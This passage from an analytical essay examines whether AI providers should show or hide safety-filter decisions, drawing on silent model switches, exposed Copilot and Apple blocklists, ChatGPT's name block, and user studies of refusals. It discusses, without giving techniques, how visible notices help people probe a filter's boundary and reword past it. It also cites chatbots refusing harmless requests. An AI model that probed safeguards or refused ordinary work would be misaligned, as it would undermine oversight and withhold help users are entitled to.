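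The third step fits the theory of safety margins, which says the margin can be narrower if attackers can't find the filter's boundary. WIRED reports that, according to Anthropic, making the safeguard visible meant applying it more broadly and catching more harmless requests.

Anthropic has not shown how much wider the visible version's classifiers are. The revised card drops the 0.03% estimate and says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. A figure for the same traffic under the visible version would have been the best public evidence of the benefit of hiding the decisions. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This looks like a false positive, but it seems to have done little harm, since the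 commenter said that the answer was good and that only the notice had revealed the switch.

A company can narrow a filter after launch and still tell users when the filter acts. Anthropic's August changes to its biology filter sharply reduced fallbacks, and users still saw a notice of each one, but the changes may also have caused the filter to miss more requests.

The fourth step is the weakest. The 0.03% was an estimate of how often the safeguard would act, not how often it would be right. Hiding the decisions also makes mistakes harder to discover, because users can't report a false positive they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that users' complaints have helped Anthropic improve its classifiers, and warns that a silent safeguard could gradually cover more subjects without anybody outside noticing. Anthropic could still get some feedback by reviewing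 samples of the flagged requests itself.

The argument also leaves out people whose requests the safeguard never touches. Take a user who receives an answer that doesn't work, with the success rates of 80% and 60% from the earlier example. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of this user's requests, the probability that it caused or at least touched the bad answer is

(0.0003 × 0.4) ÷ (0.0003 × 0.4 + 0.9997 × 0.2) ≈ 0.06%.

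For someone at an organisation where it affects 30% of requests, the same calculation gives about 46%. A few users would have good reason to suspect interference, but nearly all would be wrong to. Because users can't tell which group they are in, the policy could make many more people distrust the model than it affected.

### The rule stayed hidden

The reversal changed what users learn about a decision without telling them more about the rule, since neither version of the card gives the classifier's threshold or training examples. The protests and the apology are therefore evidence about the harm of hiding decisions. They don't show that Anthropic should publish its thresholds, and it could address most of the critics' main objections without doing so.

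Anthropic's worry about visible notices suggests that it does not think an unpublished threshold is enough to keep people from finding the boundary. It evidently expects determined users to learn a good deal about the rule from the filter's decisions. Its opinion deserves some weight because it sees the attacks on its filters, but it has published no measurement of how much faster people get round a filter when they can see it act.

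### Rules found on users' devices

Known cases of exposure are a biased sample. They leave out rules that have stayed secret and rules that somebody worked out and quietly exploited, so they can't show how often secrecy fails or how often its failure does harm. They also over-represent rules stored on users' devices, which people can inspect for as long as they like.

The 2021 preview of GitHub's programming assistant Copilot is an early example. It came with a list of about 1,170 blocked words, stored in disguised form on users' computers. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, recovered most of the list within a few months of the release. Besides slurs, it contained ordinary political terms and place names, which a programmer might need for a harmless purpose.

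Copilot's filter for offensive language was publicly known, but users couldn't see how crude it was. The discovery of the blocked words helped them understand why Copilot sometimes stopped making suggestions. It could also have helped someone avoid those words, though this would probably have produced offensive text rather than a weapon. There appears to be no documented harm from the exposure, and it is unclear how far it led GitHub to revise the list.

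Apple stored the filter rules for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in encrypted files on users' devices. In July 2025, about nine months after the first features came out, a developer published decrypted copies. Some rules rejected a text outright, while others removed or replaced particular phrases. These edits could also be hidden decisions, because a user may not realise that a sentence has been changed.

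Again, no documented harm seems to have followed, and it isn't clear what Apple changed in response. Both companies had disguised their rules, but software on the device had to apply them, so people could in practice reverse the disguise or at least test the rules there. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how long a rule kept on a server would stay secret.

### The name ChatGPT could not write

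Users can detect a hidden server-side rule from its effects. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Rumours spread quickly about who might have asked to have the name suppressed. In early December, OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT became able to write it again.

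Users could see that ChatGPT blocked the name "David Mayer", but not why. Journalists found that several other names had the same effect, including that of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. The same names caused no error through the API, which suggested that the block came from a filter on the ChatGPT product rather than from something the main model had learned. OpenAI did not publish the full rule, and it is unclear how long "David Mayer" had been blocked before anyone noticed.

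The exposure seems to have done no documented harm beyond embarrassment. Once people knew that a name stopped ChatGPT, they could try to use it to interrupt other people's work, but the discovery also led OpenAI to correct a false positive. A short explanation in the error message would probably have prevented most of the rumours, and OpenAI could have given one without revealing any other names on the list.

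### OpenAI's switches between models

At the start of September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon move conversations showing signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had chosen. That month, it began doing this for some sensitive or emotional conversations. Later in the month, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some answers came from another model and complained that nobody had told them when the switch happened.

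Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said publicly that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI had thus disclosed the general policy, but users could easily miss each switch because they had to suspect one before they had reason to ask. OpenAI kept the practice in place and did not publish the exact boundary between an ordinary emotional message and one that triggered a switch.

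In February 2026, OpenAI began moving some requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work from GPT-5.3-Codex, its new coding model, to a less capable one. Not every product displayed a notice at first, so a programmer who had read OpenAI's policy and chosen the new model might still not know which model had written a particular piece of code.

In both cases, the complaints were about the switches and the missing notices, and there is no documented harm from people learning that the switches existed. OpenAI later promised notices on all its products, which addressed the hidden decisions in its coding tools, but its classifiers and thresholds remained secret.

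## User studies: how people respond to refusals with and without reasons

Complaints about silent model switches show that some users resent them, but not how those users would have reacted to a notice or a reason. Few researchers have tested this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which sorts chatbot refusals into types, relies largely on three studies from 2024 to 2026 to describe how users react to refusals. Research on social media moderation is much more extensive, but a removed post is only partly comparable to a refused question.

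A provider that blocks a request can tell the user so, explain why, and offer a useful alternative. These may have quite different effects, and experiments often change more than one at a time.

### Reasons and alternatives

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States. Each participant asked each of four chatbots two questions, one while playing a harmless role and one while playing a harmful role. The questions were worded neutrally, so only the role made a request harmful. For example, someone asking how to prevent network intrusions might play an IT specialist or a would-be hacker.

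OpenAI's GPT-4o had written five responses to each question in advance. The first was a full answer, the second was a flat refusal, and the third was a refusal with a reason. The fourth, called redirection, offered related information instead. The fifth, called partial compliance, was a deliberately vague answer that didn't mention a refusal.

Participants rated 3,840 responses on scales from 1 to 7. Each average below is the score for a full answer plus the reported effect of that response style.

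| Response | Satisfaction | Perceived transparency | Frustration | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Compared with a flat refusal, giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.77 points, and offering related information raised it by about as much (0.71). Giving a reason raised perceived transparency much more than offering information did. No response did both, so the experiment can't show whether the benefits add up.

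Participants preferred partial compliance to the other three ways of withholding an answer. They even rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason, although it was the only one of the four that hid the refusal. They saw only one response to each question and didn't know what the vague answer had left out, so their ratings show how open a response seemed, which can differ greatly from how open it was. A provider that adjusted its chatbot to raise such ratings would end up hiding its decisions, and users who found out could react as angrily as they did to Fable 5's silent safeguard.

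A provider could avoid this by giving a partial answer and saying it had left something out, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that. Their questions were also mild, on subjects such as balanced diets and classic jokes, so many refusals must have looked like obvious mistakes. People may be more forgiving of refusals when a question sounds dangerous.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) reports two studies of refusals, one on technical limitations and one on policy restrictions. Participants found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

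### When refusals are frequent

Giving a reason for a refusal may help less when the user is refused often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with answers that were correct, false or missing. Depending on the group, the chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without a reason. The refusals were about missing knowledge, not safety, and the reason was that the chatbot had found either too little information or conflicting information.

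When people received two refusals, giving a reason raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they received four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Repetition may explain the smaller increase, since people who received four refusals saw each of the two reasons twice. A filter's notices are at least as repetitive if they only name a category such as "biology". A biologist who used Fable 5 in its first weeks would have received far more than four refusals in 18 questions, and labeling each one would probably have helped little.

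The refusals didn't significantly change participants' overall rating of the chatbot, which covered trust, competence and intention to use it again. This seems to conflict with the large drop in willingness that Zheng and colleagues found, but they asked about future use immediately after each response, while Nahar and colleagues asked once, after 18 questions, most of which the chatbot had answered. A single refusal may therefore annoy people without making them stop using a chatbot. Neither team checked whether participants used the chatbot again.

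Nahar and colleagues assigned the reasons for refusals themselves instead of basing them on anything the models had found. Participants were more satisfied with refusals that gave a plausible reason, whether or not it was true. They were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated these answers as less accurate than correct ones. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter should have acted or whether its notice is truthful.

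### What people assume when nobody explains

People who don't get an explanation often invent one. Researchers call these beliefs folk theories. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of moderation on Facebook, notes that they may be false or exaggerated. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romantic relationships with chatbots, users attributed shorter or shallower replies to a new model or tighter censorship. One asked, "Was the filter reinforced this month?"

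After OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, many users said that newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each run five times. The later models balanced caution and engagement differently, but their empathy scores were unchanged, so users may have noticed a real change and misidentified it. But the study did not test the full-size GPT-5, and users may have meant something by "empathy" that the scores didn't capture.

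Users also form theories about who is watching and what will happen next. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some American women who asked chatbots about reproductive health worried that the systems might censor information on abortion and contraception differently from state to state. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who saw a red warning, expected a ban and typed a dramatic farewell to the chatbot, but nothing happened. The warning had indicated a problem without specifying the consequences.

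*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, followed by interviews with six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. After that, he no longer felt that it was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had given it. Another user moved to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT.

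A third interviewee found openly worded refusals shaming but still came to prefer them to gentle changes of subject, which she described as "camouflaged". With an open refusal, she at least knew that something she had written had triggered the system. Her preference is the opposite of what the ratings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment would suggest, perhaps because of her long experience. She thought soft refusals could feel gentler to newcomers, but she had learned to recognise the stock phrases and felt they spoiled the rest of the conversation. One interview can't show how common that reaction is, but it suggests that a test with a single response may miss a drawback that builds up over months.

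She also liked a message in which the companion app Replika says it is still learning to talk about a subject. The message puts the blame on the app rather than the user. But if a fixed rule has blocked the subject, the message is misleading and may encourage the user to keep trying.

### The effect of a notice alone

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues told participants that a separate filter had intervened. They could only judge the chatbot as a whole, so these experiments can't show whether people would trust the main model more if they knew a filter had made the decision. No published experiment appears to test a chatbot that switches models for safety reasons and tells only some users about the switch.

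The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of notices. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that simply telling users about a model update can help restore trust after failures. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no measurable difference. A warning about the flattery slightly reduced trust and the intention to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed the advice.

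Notices can thus reduce users' goodwill towards a provider somewhat without changing their behaviour much. The comparison with filters is loose, because the warning concerned a fault in the chatbot, whereas a filter notice reports a particular decision. A notice that the chatbot has switched models also lets users decide whether to check the answer, a benefit that trust ratings don't measure. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes "route receipts" for this purpose, which would show when a fallback model had answered, but it doesn't test them with users.

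Researchers would need six groups to separate the effects of notice, reason and alternative. Four would receive a notice, either alone, with a reason, with an alternative, or with both. The other two would receive no notice, and only one of them would get an alternative. No group would get a reason without a notice, because a provider can't explain a decision it is hiding.

### Explained removals on Reddit

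Social media researchers have tracked what people do after moderators intervene, on a far larger scale than any chatbot study. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and compared users' behaviour after removals with and without explanations. Explanations were associated with lower odds of another removal. Those written by human moderators had no significant advantage over those posted by bots, which is encouraging for automated notices.

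The study was observational, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement. Moderators choose when to explain, and they may explain more often to users who seem well-meaning. Fewer removals could also mean that users had learned to follow the rules, or that some had learned to break them less noticeably. Hidden rule-breaking seems less worrying on Reddit, where other people read the posts, than in a private chat screened by a classifier.

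*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a companion survey, asked 907 Reddit users about a removed post. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why the post was removed, and 29% expressed some frustration. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. So were those who had read the community's guidelines, which suggests that it helps to publish written rules before anyone breaks them.

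Explanations don't please everyone. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots approached Reddit users who had posted toxic comments and encouraged them to be more civil. Some reflected on what they had written, but others found the conversations condescending or annoying.

The wish to know what went wrong probably carries over to chatbots, and so does the usefulness of a short automated explanation. Other parts of the Reddit evidence carry over less well:

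- Explanations on Reddit are often public. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) finds that they also influence people who merely see them, while a chatbot's notice normally reaches one person.
- Reddit users belong to communities whose norms they may want to learn. Someone asking a chatbot about a virus usually just wants the answer.
- Reddit users wrote the text that moderators removed. When output screening stops an answer, the user may never have seen the offending passage and can't tell what to change.
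- A chatbot user can try another wording within seconds, at little risk to any reputation.

The last difference makes reasons more useful to honest chatbot users and also to people trying to get past the filter.

### Whether reasons help honest users more

None of these studies measures whether a reason helps honest users rephrase more than it helps people trying to get round a rule. The Reddit research follows later behaviour but does not separate honest mistakes from evasion. Zheng and colleagues compared harmless and harmful roles, but participants couldn't make a second attempt.

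In Zheng and colleagues' data, giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.78 points in the harmless role and 0.74 in the harmful one, compared with a flat refusal. They write that people in the harmful role reacted worse to refusals, but adding up all the terms in their regression puts satisfaction with a flat refusal about 0.7 points higher in the harmful role than in the harmless one. That makes sense if people mind a refusal less when they think they deserve it. However, ordinary people playing a harmful role for a few minutes are poor substitutes for determined attackers.

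Telling users only which subject triggered a block probably helps honest users more than attackers, who usually know it already. A gardener asking about pesticides may have no idea why the question was blocked, and could add the missing context if the notice mentioned chemical weapons. More detailed reasons reduce this advantage, because a notice that identified the offending phrase would show both gardeners and attackers exactly what to change.

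Explaining a refusal is less useful when the request falls in the safety margin, because the provider means to block such requests. Even an honest user who rewords one until it passes is getting around the rule. An alternative, such as an answer from a fallback model, helps this user more than an explanation would.

Some users also look for ways around a rule they understand. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Character.AI users who were frustrated by filters on sexual role-play and asked one another on Reddit how to avoid them. A better explanation would probably not have satisfied them, since they objected to the rule itself.

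The balance also depends on how many people of each kind the filter stops. The filter in the invented service used earlier flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges and 95 harmful ones. Suppose giving a reason raises the share of people who get an answer on their second attempt from 30% to 50% among harmless users and from 10% to 20% among attackers. About 1,000 more harmless users then get an answer, as do nine or ten more attackers. The attackers' success rate doubles, but roughly 105 harmless users benefit for each attacker who does. That trade would be excellent for a filter against insults but perhaps unacceptable for one against biological weapons.

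A provider could replace these invented percentages with real ones by randomly varying the notice shown after a block, counting how many harmless users then get an answer, and giving red-teamers the same notices to see how much the notices help them. Platforms have already linked users' experiences to their behaviour. For example, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues surveyed 10,487 people who had broken Twitter's rules and matched their answers to their activity on the site.
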